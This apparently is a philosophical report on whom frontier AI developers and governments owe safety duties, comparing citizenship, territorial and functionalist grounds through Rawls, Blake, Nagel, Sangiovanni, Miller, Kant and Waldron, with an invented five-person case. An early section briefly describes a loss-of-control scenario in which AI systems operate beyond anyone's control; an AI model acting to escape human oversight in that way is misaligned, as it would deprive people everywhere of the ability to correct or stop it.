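# Who Is Owed Duties in Global AI Governance: Citizenship, Borders, Dependence and Effects

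## The question of who is owed duties, and the terms it needs

Global AI governance is the loose collection of laws, treaties, technical standards and company policies that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence across national borders. Much of it concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, program, analyse images and operate a computer, whereas a narrow system does a single job. A few companies in a few states decide what frontier models can do and when to release them, and the results affect people everywhere. Philosophers have long debated how far duties of justice extend beyond the state. The practical question now is to whom frontier AI developers, and the governments with power over them, owe safety and oversight. The candidates are fellow citizens, everyone within the state's borders, people who have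 come to depend on a model, people a model would affect whatever they did, and all human beings.

### Few producers, many people affected

Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps a list of notable AI models, which its staff choose for technical advance, historical importance or citations. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) sorts the list's 95 models from 2025 by country and by maker. Researchers at institutions in the United States contributed to 50 of them, researchers in China to 30 and researchers in South Korea to 5, with one model each for Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. The list is not complete, and it can include models that are not at the frontier. Even fewer countries and companies probably build frontier models, because developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according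 to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

Ownership of computing capacity is also concentrated. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, has said that five technology companies own more than 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to The Straits Times' *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way*. More governments now have "sovereign AI" strategies to build their own models and infrastructure, but Stanford HAI finds that advanced development and large-scale computing are still concentrated in a small number of countries. Outsiders also have few ways to check developers' work, because the developers of 80 of the 95 models did not release their training code.

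Far more people are on the receiving side. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half the population uses them, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%. Low use deprives a country of many of the benefits but does much less to protect it from the dangers, because several of the harms that worry safety researchers can occur without a local user.

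Cyberattacks are the plainest case, since an attacker in one country can break into a network in another. Criminals and state-linked groups already use general-purpose models in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. A pathogen built with a model's help would cross borders with the people it infected. How much models help is unsettled, but in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new releases because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In a loss-of-control scenario, AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this, but they used evidence published before December 2025, and a judgement that old needs rechecking in this field. Economic disruption spreads more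 slowly, through trade and employment. The same evidence showed no effect on overall employment but some weakening of demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing, and economists disagree about what comes next.

Some decisions are also irreversible. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output), no government at home or abroad can recall them. Yet the vast majority of states have no direct part in international discussions of how to govern AI, according to *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026).

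### Who owes, to whom, and what

*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) describes justice as settling "who owes what to whom". The phrase combines three questions, and it is easy to slip from one to another without noticing.

Suppose someone says that an American AI company owes nothing to hospital patients in another country. The speaker may mean that the patients' own government should protect them, which is a claim about the duty-bearer, the one who must act. Or the speaker may mean that the company owes foreigners nothing at all, which is a claim about the beneficiary, the person to whom the bearer owes the action. The speaker may also mean that the company must not injure the patients but need not share its profits with them, which is a claim about the content of the duty. A good argument for any one of these claims neither supports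 nor weakens the other two.

Several parties can bear duties toward the same patient. The developer controls testing and release. The government of the state where the developer works can inspect, license or forbid, and the patient's own government can decide what its hospitals buy. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a state's duty to protect life covers people abroad when AI development within its territory threatens them. The paper extends to AI a similar principle that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights had stated for cross-border environmental damage.

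In philosophy, the scope of justice is the set of people who owe duties of justice to one another, or to whom others owe such duties. A ground of duty is the fact about people or their relations that makes a duty apply, such as common citizenship or a risk that one party imposes on another. Abizadeh (2007), in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion*, distinguishes scope from the site of justice, which is the kind of thing that principles of justice govern, such as institutions, rules, or the acts and character of individuals. A licensing law for AI models is one possible site, and a company's decision to release a model is another. The site does not determine the scope, since someone can hold that justice governs only a state's main institutions and still think that those institutions owe duties of justice to people abroad.

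Abizadeh also distinguishes three kinds of condition, which bear on the question of grounds. An existence condition must already be in place before any demand of justice arises. An instrumental condition is something people need in order to carry out what justice demands. A constitutive condition is itself part of what justice demands. The difference between the first two matters for AI, where Tallberg and colleagues found in 2023 that no institution had become the core global regulator. If a shared regulator is an existence condition, then without one the duties of justice that presuppose it do not arise between developers and foreigners. If it is an instrumental condition, its absence is a failing, and justice demands that somebody fill the gap so far as this is feasible. The absence of a world regulator therefore cannot by itself settle who is inside the scope of justice, although people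 sometimes cite it as if it could.

### Four kinds of duty

The remaining question, "what", has at least four answers worth keeping apart.

Duties of economic equality are comparative, meaning that they concern how people fare relative to others. A person can have a complaint under them without being poor or hurt. The best-known example is the American philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which holds that inequalities in income, wealth and similar goods are just only if they benefit the worst-off. Applied to AI, a duty of this type would concern who receives the profits, jobs and access to models.

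A duty not to harm people does not depend on how well off they are compared with others. If a developer's carelessness lets a model shut down a power grid, the people who lose power have a complaint whether they are richer or poorer than the developer's shareholders. Most safety duties, meaning duties to assess, prevent, warn of, protect against or repair harm from an AI system, are duties of this kind. The fit is imperfect, because when a criminal uses a model to attack the grid, the developer did not carry out the attack. It takes further argument to show that the developer contributed to the harm by releasing the model, rather than only failing to stop it.

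Humanitarian duties are duties to relieve severe need. They rest on no special relation between helper and helped, and the helper need not have caused the need. A state with strong cyber defences that helps a foreign hospital recover from a third party's attack is fulfilling a humanitarian duty, if it has a duty to help at all. Unlike duties of equality, duties to relieve need can end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013, revised June 2026) illustrates this with Rawls's duty to assist societies that lack the means or institutions to govern themselves decently. That duty is related to humanitarian duties but differs from them because it holds between whole peoples. It ends once every society can sustain decent institutions, whereas the difference principle applies continuously to economic life.

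Lastly, there are rights to a say in how a decision is made. The matching duty is to let the person take part, directly or through a representative. Tallberg and colleagues put these rights under democracy, the ideal that concerns "who has political power over whom", and treat justice separately. The separation is useful because a developer could test its models with perfect care and harm no one, and a foreigner could still object that nobody had asked her. Türk made this sort of objection when he responded to talk of civilisational collapse by asking "who decides what chances we take?" Some arguments for including more states in decisions do not appeal to a right, though. Perhaps the strongest, according to *Architecture Without an Architect*, is that any regime has to be global to be effective, as with climate or pandemics. That gives powerful states a reason to include the others, but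 does not show that they have a duty to do so.

The four kinds can differ in scope. Cosmopolitanism is the view that the basic duties of justice hold among all human beings. Statism is the view that duties of economic equality hold only among people who share a state, so a statist can accept every safety duty toward people abroad without contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places the philosopher Thomas Nagel at the extreme end of statism because he denies that any claims of justice hold outside the state. Even he accepts obligations to prevent people anywhere from starving or being assaulted or murdered. He calls these obligations humanitarian, using the word more broadly than it is used above to include protection from violence, but they are still duties. Anyone who argues from statism that a developer may ignore risks to foreigners therefore needs another premise and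 has to defend it separately.

### Five people and one model

An invented case helps show where the criteria lead to different conclusions. A developer in state A releases a frontier model. Ana is a citizen of A and lives there. Ben is a foreigner living in A, and Carla is a citizen of A living abroad. All three use the model casually and could easily replace it.

Dev is a foreigner living abroad whose hospital runs on the model and has no substitute for it. He may never have used the model himself, but his treatment depends on what the developer does with it. Emeka, also a foreigner abroad, uses no AI, but a pandemic or cyberattack that the model made possible would still harm him. His situation is normal in countries where fewer than one person in ten uses these systems.

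Under the citizenship criterion, a bearer owes duties to a person because that person is a legal member of a state. Under the territorial criterion, the bearer owes them because the person is within the state's borders. A functional criterion bases duties on a relation that needs regulating, regardless of the parties' citizenship. This report uses two versions of it. The first requires dependence, meaning that a person relies on another's decisions for something important and has no adequate substitute they could reasonably obtain. The second requires an inescapable effect, meaning one that a person cannot avoid by any step they could reasonably be asked to take.

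| Person | Situation | Citizenship | Territory | Dependence | Inescapable effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Citizen of A, lives in A, casual user | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ben | Foreigner, lives in A, casual user | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Carla | Citizen of A, lives abroad, casual user | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Dev | Foreigner abroad, hospital has no substitute | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Emeka | Foreigner abroad, uses no AI | No | No | No | Yes |

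A "yes" means that the criterion, taken alone, gives the developer or the government of A grounds for a duty toward that person. Everyone has a "yes" in the last column because a pandemic would reach Ana at home as surely as it would reach Emeka. Ben and Carla are included to separate citizenship from territory, which coincide for most people. Dev and Emeka are included to separate reliance on a model from exposure to its effects.

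These verdicts are preliminary. A "no" for Dev under citizenship concerns only what A's government and developer owe him. His own state may owe him a great deal because he is its citizen, including some care over what its hospitals buy. The columns also don't specify what the duty requires. One could consistently use citizenship to decide who shares in the gains from the model and inescapable effects to decide whom its developer must protect.

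The table has no column for being human because it would give the same five answers as inescapable effects. The two grounds give different answers only for someone the model could not reach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of the lost city of Atlantis is close to such a case. Theorists who tie economic equality to shared institutions hold that if Atlantis surfaced, the rest of the world would owe its people no duties of distributive justice, since the Atlanteans had never shared an institution with anyone else. For someone who thinks that being human is enough to be owed these duties, the Atlanteans' isolation would make no difference.

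## Citizenship and shared institutions as grounds of duty

Most people think that a government owes more to its own citizens than to foreigners, but citizenship, a legal status that most people get at birth, does not by itself explain why. Nath, in *On the scope and grounds of social equality*, calls it a "placeholder" for other facts about belonging to a state. Philosophers have proposed several such facts: people who share a state live under the same basic institutions, face the same coercive laws, have those laws made in their name, keep the state running for one another, and often belong to one nation. Each fact applies to a slightly different group of people. The philosophers who rely on these facts were asking who has a claim to economic equality, and whether their arguments also support duties about safety is a separate question.

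### Rawls's two levels

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls's argument for equality within a society starts from luck. Nobody earns the social class or talents they are born with, so if some people end up poorer because of them, that needs justifying. How much class and talent count depends on a society's main institutions, such as its constitution, property law and economic organisation, which Rawls calls the basic structure. He asks what principles people would choose for this structure under fair conditions, without knowing their own position, and concludes that they would choose the difference principle.

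In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls repeats the exercise with peoples, meaning organised political societies, in place of individuals. Their representatives do not know how large or rich their own people is, but they know it has enough to sustain decent institutions, which Rawls holds is all a people needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the eight principles they agree on, which include respecting one another's independence, keeping treaties, fighting only in self-defence, honouring human rights and assisting societies that cannot sustain decent institutions. None of the eight limits how much richer one people may be than another.

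Rawls treats the two levels differently partly because peoples share no basic structure, only the principles they follow in dealing with one another. He also thinks that a people's wealth depends mostly on its political culture and institutions. On this view, rich and poor peoples are living with the results of their own decisions about saving, education and population, and it would be disrespectful to make one people compensate another for those results.

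Among early critics, Thomas Pogge argued that nationality is as much an accident of birth as class or race, and Charles Beitz argued that trade had already created a worldwide scheme of cooperation. Brian Barry replied that trade alone does not create such a scheme, since prehistoric peoples traded pottery and weapons without forming a single cooperative enterprise. Tan (2006), in *The Boundary of Justice and the Justice of Boundaries*, identifies a gap in Rawls's argument. Rawls accepts that peoples, like citizens, should cooperate on terms that the others could reasonably accept, but he does not fully explain why this ideal leads him to the difference principle at home but only to a duty of assistance abroad.

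Rawls considers a gap in wealth between peoples unjust if it stops them from negotiating treaties as equals or tempts the stronger to interfere with the weaker. A gap in AI capability could have the same effects. A state whose models could find flaws in every other state's networks would not bargain with those states on equal terms. Rawls thought such problems were unlikely among well-governed peoples, partly because good institutions would make even the poorer ones fairly strong. But good institutions may not make them strong enough if only a few states can build the technology.

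### Coercion that needs justifying

Michael Blake, in *Distributive Justice, State Coercion, and Autonomy* (2001), tries to supply the explanation that Rawls left out. He begins with the claim that everyone is entitled to the conditions of an autonomous life, in which they can form and pursue their own plans. Coercion threatens autonomy because it puts someone else's decision in place of one's own, so anyone who coerces must offer a justification that the coerced person could reasonably accept. A modern state constantly coerces its members, not only through criminal law but also through property, contract and tax laws, which largely settle how much each member ends up with. The members who end up with least could reasonably reject the arrangement if a feasible alternative would treat them better. To justify its coercion to them, the state has to limit inequality.

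Foreigners lack this complaint, because a different state's laws settle what they own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Canadian whose economic life is closely tied to the United States. Canadian law still governs her, and she has no vote in American elections. Blake thinks that she and everyone else can still claim the conditions of an autonomous life, which extreme poverty or insecurity would take away. This claim does not depend on how much others have or on where a person lives.

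Abizadeh objects that Blake's argument overlooks borders. States use force to keep people out, so by Blake's own reasoning they owe those people a justification. In *Immigration, Jurisdiction, and Exclusion* (2013), Blake agrees that armed guards enforce borders and that a state must justify this force to the people it excludes. Eric Cavallero argues that powerful states also use force against outsiders to enforce international property rules, by invading countries that break them or covertly deposing their governments.

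A defender of Blake can answer that different kinds of coercion need different justifications. Turning a traveller away closes one option, whereas tax and property law shape nearly everything a resident can earn or own. Plausibly, only tax and property law must be justified by how the worst-off fare. The defender can then keep Blake's conclusion about equality, but concedes that a state must justify itself to any foreigner it coerces. A law that barred foreigners from using a frontier model, backed by penalties, would also need such a justification.

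### Rules made in the subjects' name

In *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), Nagel treats coercion as only half of the explanation. Citizens have to obey the state's laws, but each is also "one of those in whose name its authority is exercised". Pomona College's course notes *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018) pick out this phrase as central. Mráz (2010), in *Coercion, Responsibility and the Scope of Justice*, breaks the view into two conditions. A coercive political authority must exist, and the effects it imposes must be attributable to the people it coerces. Suppose a school funding law leaves some children with bad schools. Every citizen bears some responsibility, since the state passed the law on behalf of them all, and the parents of those children can demand a justification from the rest. Nagel thinks that people who share no state have only humanitarian obligations to each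 other.

Under Nagel's test, a ruler could escape duties of justice by dropping any claim to a mandate, as A. J. Julius pointed out in *Nagel's Atlas* (2006). A dictator who says openly that he rules for his own benefit does not act in his subjects' name, so by this test he would owe them less than an elected government owes its citizens. Abizadeh calls the principle behind the test "perverse". Chilton and Davis, in *Equality, Procedural Justice, and the World Trade Organization*, list Julius's article among the early and influential criticisms of Nagel.

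Nagel defends his view by reading "in their name" broadly. A colonial power that expects people to uphold its laws, and claims the laws serve them, counts as ruling in their name even if they cannot vote. This reading covers most dictators, who want people to treat their orders as law. It excludes rulers who rely on force alone, although their subjects seem to have the strongest complaint of anyone. Nagel did not design the test for AI companies, but it would give equally odd results for them. A developer that promised to benefit all humanity would owe justice to everyone, while a competitor that promised only to enrich its shareholders would owe it to nobody.

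The broad reading also makes it harder to exclude international bodies. Cohen and Sabel (2006), in *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?*, focus on the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets trade rules for its member states. A government can legally leave, but it would lose access to world markets and its people would become poorer. "Opting out is not a real option", they write, and so the WTO has a direct rule-making relationship with the citizens of its members. In Nath's example of how such rules affect people, changes in international intellectual property law force Indian makers of generic drugs to close, and Malaysians then lose medicines they could afford.

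Nagel regards bodies like the WTO as bargains between governments, which then answer to their own citizens. On this view, the Malaysian patients should complain to their own government for accepting the rules. Cohen and Sabel find that suggestion almost facetious, because everyone knows that Malaysia could not realistically have refused. I think they have the stronger argument, but only against one form of statism. They distinguish weak statism, on which only economic equality requires a shared state, from strong statism, on which every duty beyond the humanitarian minimum requires one. The WTO is good evidence against the strong version. A weak statist can still say that the WTO must take account of everyone its rules bind without having to make them equally rich.

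Frontier AI has no equivalent of the WTO, so the argument does not yet apply to a global AI regulator. It may apply to companies, because a country whose hospitals depend on a supplier can find that supplier as hard to leave as the WTO, even though the supplier makes no law.

### Reciprocity, and foreigners who contribute

Some critics think that citizens' duties of economic justice to one another don't depend on coercion. If a state lost all its means of enforcement but its people went on paying taxes and obeying the law, it would be strange for those duties to disappear. In *Global Justice, Reciprocity, and the State* (2007), Andrea Sangiovanni therefore bases them on what people do for each other.

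Nobody can plan a life without physical security, a working legal system and a stable market. A state can provide these goods only because its citizens and residents fund it, obey its laws and help run it. People who benefit from others' contributions owe them a fair return, and Sangiovanni argues that a fair return for goods this basic includes a limit on inequality. He also claims that people support one another in this way only within states. Foreigners can still have claims to humanitarian help and to fair terms in any cooperation they take part in. In *Revising Sangiovanni's reciprocity-based internationalism*, Heaney (2016) assumes the moral premise about fair returns but rejects the claim that such support exists only within states.

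Foreigners contribute to other countries' economies. Nath's examples are Bangladeshi workers who sew clothes for an American company, and the Jamaican and Mexican seasonal workers that Canadian farms rely on. Foreigners also contribute to AI. Data workers, many of them in low-wage countries, label images, grade models' answers and mark violent or abusive text so that developers can train models to avoid it. Users contribute when a developer trains on their conversations, and so do people whose writing developers have collected from the internet, often without asking.

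Sangiovanni can reply that these people contribute to a product, whereas his argument concerns contributions to the state. A data worker in Nairobi helps to build an American company's model but does not help to maintain the American legal system. She has a claim to decent pay, to protection from the psychological harm the work can cause, and perhaps to some of the profits, but these claims arise from her work for the company. It would be worse to reply that any one user's data hardly affect a model, since any one taxpayer's payment hardly affects a state either.

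The better reply could weaken with time. If a government comes to run its tax collection, courts or defence on frontier models, the people who trained those models will have helped sustain institutions its citizens rely on. By Sangiovanni's reasoning, some foreign data workers would then have a claim closer to a citizen's. It is hard to say how much closer. Labelling data for a few months contributes much less than a lifetime of paying taxes and obeying the law, and the worker's own government probably benefits from foreign contributions in turn.

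### Nationality

David Miller's argument starts from the nation rather than the state. He defines a nation as a group of people who share an identity and a public culture and recognise one another as belonging together. Such relationships matter to how people's lives go, and, as with families and friends, being in one partly means owing the other members something extra. Compatriots therefore have special claims on one another. Miller also doubts that equality makes sense as a global standard, because nations differ over which goods matter most and a self-governing nation has to live with some of the consequences of its choices.

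Miller still recognizes substantial duties to foreigners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes nationalists like him as committed only to the modest conclusion that the right principles within a nation may not be the right ones globally. Tan lists Miller, Rawls and Nagel among the critics of global equality who accept duties to help people who cannot meet their basic needs. Alasdair MacIntyre has a much stronger view of patriotism, on which a person's birthplace and ancestry partly determine what virtuous action is for them. He considers such patriotism incompatible with impartial morality. His view is a better starting point than Miller's for denying foreigners' claims altogether.

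### Ben and Carla

Most people live where they are citizens, so these theories have the same implications for them. The implications differ for Ben, the foreigner who lives in A, and Carla, the citizen of A who lives abroad. Rawls offers little help with either case because he assumed that societies are more or less self-sufficient. The other four accounts have the following implications for economic equality.

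| What makes equality apply | Ben, foreigner living in A | Carla, citizen of A living abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Coercive law (Blake) | Yes: A's property and tax law governs him | Mostly no: another state's law governs her |
| Coercive law made in one's name (Nagel) | Coerced, but has no national vote | Represented, but mostly not coerced |
| Supporting the state (Sangiovanni) | Yes: he pays taxes and obeys the law | Only so far as she still supports A |
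| Nationality (Miller) | Only if he has come to share the national identity | Usually yes |

Ben and Carla each meet only one of Nagel's two conditions. Ben is subject to A's laws but is not a joint author of them, while Carla is a joint author but is not subject to most of them. Read strictly, the test would give neither of them a claim to equality. The broad reading supports Ben's claim, since A expects him to uphold its laws, but does little for Carla's. Under Sangiovanni's account, her claim depends on details such as whether A taxes her. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, but most countries do not.

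So Blake and Sangiovanni, two of the main defenders of special duties within the state, mostly support a territorial criterion. Of the four accounts, only Miller's clearly favours Carla, and it does so because of her national identity, of which a passport is imperfect evidence. If A's government gave every citizen a share of the income from AI but gave long-term foreign residents nothing, Blake's and Sangiovanni's arguments would count against that policy.

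### From equality to safety

If one of these theories is correct and A owes economic equality only to its own people, it does not follow that A owes protection from dangerous AI only to them. Each theory identifies a condition that adds a comparative duty to the duties people already have. Where that condition is absent, people lack only the added duty. *Duties to the Global Poor and Minimalism about Global Justice* describes a position on which people have substantial duties to compatriots and only minimal, negative duties to foreigners, meaning duties not to harm them. Even someone who holds that very restrictive view has to object if a developer carelessly exposes foreigners to a pandemic.

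The reasons behind the theories do not extend to safety either. Rawls accepts unequal wealth between peoples because he thinks it results from their own decisions. No decision by Emeka's country produced A's model, so respect for its decisions is no reason to leave it with the damage. Rawls's human rights also include a minimum of physical security. Blake objects to coercion because it undermines autonomy, and a long blackout or a deadly epidemic would destroy the conditions of autonomy more thoroughly than a tax law could. Sangiovanni's argument concerns what people owe in return for benefits they have received, but Emeka can have a claim against being injured without having benefited A. Miller's special duties to compatriots are in addition to a minimum that he thinks everyone can claim.

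Nagel's theory may even support shared institutions for safety. According to Mráz, Nagel thinks people have a duty to leave the state of nature, a condition without common political authority, to secure basic rights and humanitarian standards. Nagel denies that states have a similar duty to form a global authority. Mráz argues that this is inconsistent and that Nagel's reasons for having states are also reasons for having a global authority, which would then bring global economic equality with it. A reader who rejects that conclusion can still accept that if separate states cannot protect people from a particular danger, the reasons for having a state are also reasons for states to manage that danger together.

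These theories say very little about risk. A developer that releases a model usually creates some chance of harm, which may be small or disputed, along with benefits that may also reach foreigners. Accepting that nobody may recklessly endanger foreigners does not settle how much testing is enough, or whether A may give its own citizens' interests more weight. Tan distinguishes the claim that equality has no place outside the state from the claim that it has a place but duties to compatriots outweigh it. A government could make the second kind of argument about safety, accepting a duty to foreigners but putting its citizens first. That is reasonable when it has too few experts to help everyone after an attack, but much less reasonable when its citizens would profit from creating the danger.

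These theories apply even less to private developers. A company does not tax people or govern in their name, and Rawls did not intend his principles to apply inside private associations such as churches and universities. Miller's argument concerns people as well as institutions, so it might give an executive some reason to favour compatriots, but it would not give her a reason to accept a danger to foreigners that she would refuse to impose at home.

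### The case for leaving safety to each state

The conclusion that safety duties stop at the border requires a further premise, such as that only a person's own government is responsible for protecting them from AI. This premise is more defensible than simple indifference to foreigners.

One argument for it appeals to democratic mandate. Officials in A hold power on behalf of A's citizens and spend their money. If a regulator delayed a useful medical model for a year because it posed a slight risk abroad, patients in A would go without it for other people's benefit, and they might fairly ask who had authorised the delay. This is a good reason to limit how much A spends on strengthening foreign hospitals, but it does not justify A in endangering people abroad, because citizens cannot give their government a permission they do not have themselves. Ana may not put Emeka in serious danger for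 her own gain, so she cannot authorise A to do it for her. Failing to stop a private company from endangering Emeka is still different from endangering him directly. But governments routinely stop people from injuring others, and it does not usually matter to them that the victim lives across the border.

Another argument is that Emeka, unlike voters in A, cannot remove A's government if it fails to protect him, so he may be better off relying on a government that answers to him than on a duty he cannot enforce. Responding to a similar argument about global equality, Tan separates what justice demands from how it is enforced. People can regard the United Nations target for development aid, 0.7% of gross national income, as a requirement of justice while knowing that most rich countries miss it. Tan adds that international law and institutions do secure some compliance without a world government.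 Emeka's lack of a vote in A also makes it more important that A's politicians have a duty not to neglect him, because they lose nothing at the polls if they do.

The strongest argument is that states should divide the labour. If each government protects its own population, everyone has a protector who knows local conditions, and no one has to work out who is responsible for whom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Justice* notes that under the existing system of states it often seems quite clear who ought to do what. Robert Goodin similarly explains duties to compatriots as general duties that people have assigned to particular states. Someone who argues like this can agree that Emeka's safety matters as much as Ana's but hold that another government is responsible for protecting him.

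But a division of labour works only if each government can do its part. Emeka's government can secure its own networks, stock medical supplies and decide what its hospitals buy. It cannot test an unreleased model in another country or order the developer to wait, and nobody can recall the weights after publication. Testing the model and delaying its release fall to the developer and to A because only they can do these things. A could hand over more of the work by sharing test results early and giving other governments time to prepare before a release, but until it does, it cannot reasonably leave that work to them.

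## Functionalist theories and effects that people cannot escape

Emeka shares no government, tax system or national identity with the people who decide whether to release A's model. His only connection to them is that their decision could kill him and he can do little about it. Functionalists think such a connection can be enough to create duties of justice between people. They reason that justice has a purpose, such as securing fair terms among people who cannot avoid affecting one another, so its duties apply wherever people affect one another in that way, whatever their citizenship. Similarly, a speed limit binds tourists as well as citizens because any driver could hit someone.

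In a functionalist theory, who is owed duties of justice, and what they are owed, depends on the purpose of justice. If justice exists to settle disputes over land, it mostly concerns people who live near one another. If it exists to prevent people from seriously injuring each other, it extends as far as those injuries do. If it exists to keep people's chances in life roughly equal, it requires much more of people than care about safety. Anyone making a functionalist argument about AI therefore has to specify that purpose before concluding who has a claim.

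### Two uses of the word "functionalist"

In the theory of territorial rights, "functionalism" has a settled meaning. Anthony Taylor, in *Territorial Jurisdiction*, defines it as the view that states' rights over territory are "grounded solely in their successful performance of their morally required functions". He lists Allen Buchanan, Thomas Christiano, Jonathan Quong and Jeremy Waldron as defenders. According to Mikalsen's *The Irrelevance of History* (2020), Anna Stilz and Margaret Moore used the label in 2011 and 2015. Mikalsen contrasts functionalists with voluntarists, who think a state may rule only land whose owners agreed to join it, and nationalists, who think a state's claim comes from a nation's historical attachment to the land. Voluntarists and nationalists look at how a state came to have its territory, while functionalists look at how well it governs now.

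Functionalists also disagree about what states are for. Mikalsen separates consequentialists, who think a state should promote some good such as welfare, from Kantians, who think it should protect individuals' basic rights and secure fair terms between them. A consequentialist could in principle approve an AI release that endangered Emeka if enough other people gained from it, which a Kantian would find much harder to accept.

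Applied to justice as a whole, "functionalist" refers more loosely to any view on which the purpose of justice determines who owes duties to whom. Eva Erman similarly argues that the requirements of legitimacy vary with an institution's function, and human rights lawyers have their own idea of "functional" jurisdiction. The territorial theories are still the best place to begin, because they explain in the most detail why unavoidable contact should create duties.

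### Kant's neighbours

Huber (2016), in *No right to unilaterally claim your territory*, sets out Kant's argument from freedom to the state. Everyone has an equal right to pursue their own purposes without being subject to other people's choices. Almost any lasting purpose requires things that other people leave alone, such as a field or a house. But a farmer who fences a field imposes a new obligation on everyone else to stay out, without their agreement, and if they dispute the boundary, he judges his own case. Nobody has that kind of authority over an equal. A common authority that makes and enforces law for everyone solves this problem, because people who respect the farmer's field are then obeying a public rule and not the farmer.

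Kant concludes that people who cannot avoid dealing with one another must enter a common legal order, and that they may compel anyone who refuses. Miller, in *Neo-Kantian Theories of Self-Determination*, points out that this argument does not depend on consent or on how the state came about. The duty arises from unavoidable contact, so the inhabitants of two islands who never met would have no duty to form a state together.

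Waldron (2011), in *The Principle of Proximity*, uses this argument against the idea that a political community should consist of people who share a culture, language or religion. He thinks people should form states with those who live near them, particularly those they would otherwise fight. Their most frequent and varied conflicts will be with people who are, in Kant's phrase, "unavoidably side by side" with them. Law can also regulate conflicts at a distance, but neighbours quarrel about so many things that they need the dense and complicated law of a state. Waldron's earlier article (1993) begins with principles of justice that have a limited range. Pomona College's teaching notes for *Philosophy 33* give the example of "one person, one vote", which covers only a particular body of citizens. A state has to interpret such principles and make them concrete.

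All this explains why people need a state better than it explains which state they should have. Miller observes that Kant's criterion would give a clear answer in a world of small islands separated by wide seas. But on a continent, people near a border have close neighbours on both sides of it. Waldron replies that once a border exists, people come to deal more with others on their own side. That may be true, but as Huber objects, it explains how states consolidated their hold on a territory without showing what entitled them to it.

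Stilz tries to solve this problem with occupancy rights. On her view, as Huber describes it, a person has a right to live in a place if she lives there or used to, if living there is central to her relationships and plans, and if she came to be there through no fault of her own. This right does not depend on any state, so it can explain why it is wrong to drive nomads off their land. A state has a claim to its territory because it legitimately represents people who hold occupancy rights there and who have a recent history of running a state together. Huber finds the argument circular because a group must already have shared a state before its members' occupancy rights add up to a claim to territory, so the theory again relies on the borders that happen to exist.

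Lea Ypi accepts that nobody can fully justify a border to the people it shuts out. In her view, states hold their territory provisionally, on condition that they work towards a global authority that could settle all their claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Territorial Rights and Territorial Justice* objects that universal agreement on territory is far off, so in practice the theory accepts whatever states exist.

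Mikalsen thinks functionalists need neither history nor the promise of a world authority. He calls his theory "pure" because it rests on one idea, that everyone has an equal right to freedom. People can be equally free only under public legal institutions, and those institutions have to work territorially. A state that provides such institutions well enough therefore has an exclusive right to rule its territory, whatever happened in the past.

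The difficulty over borders is much less serious for safety duties. A theory of territory has to assign a field to one state because two states cannot both have final authority over who owns it. Duties of care do not compete in this way, so a developer can owe careful testing to people on both sides of every border without anyone having to decide where one group ends and the next begins. Kant's idea that people should not have to live at the mercy of someone else's private decision still applies to these duties.

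### Acting at a distance

Kant and Waldron could treat neighbours as the people most likely to affect one another. Robert Goodin's *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024) explains why this was reasonable and why it no longer is. People who live close together usually deal with one another more often, over a wider range of matters, more deeply and with more certainty. Those features of their dealings give them a reason to make decisions together, and nearness was only ever a convenient sign that the features were present.

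Goodin imagines Japan shortly before Commodore Perry's arrival in 1853 as a country completely closed to the outside. The people living near one another, those affected by the government and those subject to its laws would all be the same people. Trade, war and laws that apply abroad have since separated the three groups. Software separates them further, because a copy of a model works equally well next door and on another continent.

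Goodin's four features also show that Dev and Emeka have different relations with A's developer. Dev's hospital uses the model every day, so his connection to the developer is frequent and certain. It is also deep because his treatment depends on the model, although it concerns only his health. Emeka's connection is neither frequent nor certain. It may never affect him, but if it does, he could die. Goodin allows for such cases, saying that a single, unlikely dealing with an oncologist can matter more to someone than frequent dealings with other people.

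Goodin wrote about who should vote. Frequency and range may be important for that question, since people who share many problems have reason to share a legislature. Both matter much less for protection from harm. For example, a driver owes the same care to a stranger crossing the road as to a neighbour he sees every morning.

Waldron could accept this and keep most of his theory. He already allows that law can regulate conflicts at a distance without the machinery of a state. International aviation has worked that way for decades, with common safety standards among countries that have very different tax and property laws. Ana and Ben need a whole legal system in common because they share roads, courts and a housing market. Emeka may need only a few rules about testing models, reporting accidents and delaying dangerous releases. Goodin adds that making such rules permanent is practical because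 it takes less effort than bargaining again each time the same kind of dispute comes up. Without standing rules, a developer that took foreigners seriously would have to negotiate with nearly 200 governments before every release.

Huber's later article *Putting proximity in its place* (2020) argues that nearness cannot divide the world into peoples or territories because it is a matter of degree. But he thinks it is a good guide to how existing states should be organised internally, and that a state organised this way would give less weight to the difference between insiders and outsiders. That helps Ben, who lives beside A's citizens without being one, but not Emeka.

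### Whether justice needs a shared structure

Some followers of Rawls would object that principles of justice apply to a society's basic structure, that no global basic structure exists, and that justice is therefore not global. Abizadeh replies by distinguishing between existence, constitutive and instrumental conditions. The lack of a global basic structure limits the scope of justice only if such a structure is an existence condition, something that must be in place before any demands of justice arise.

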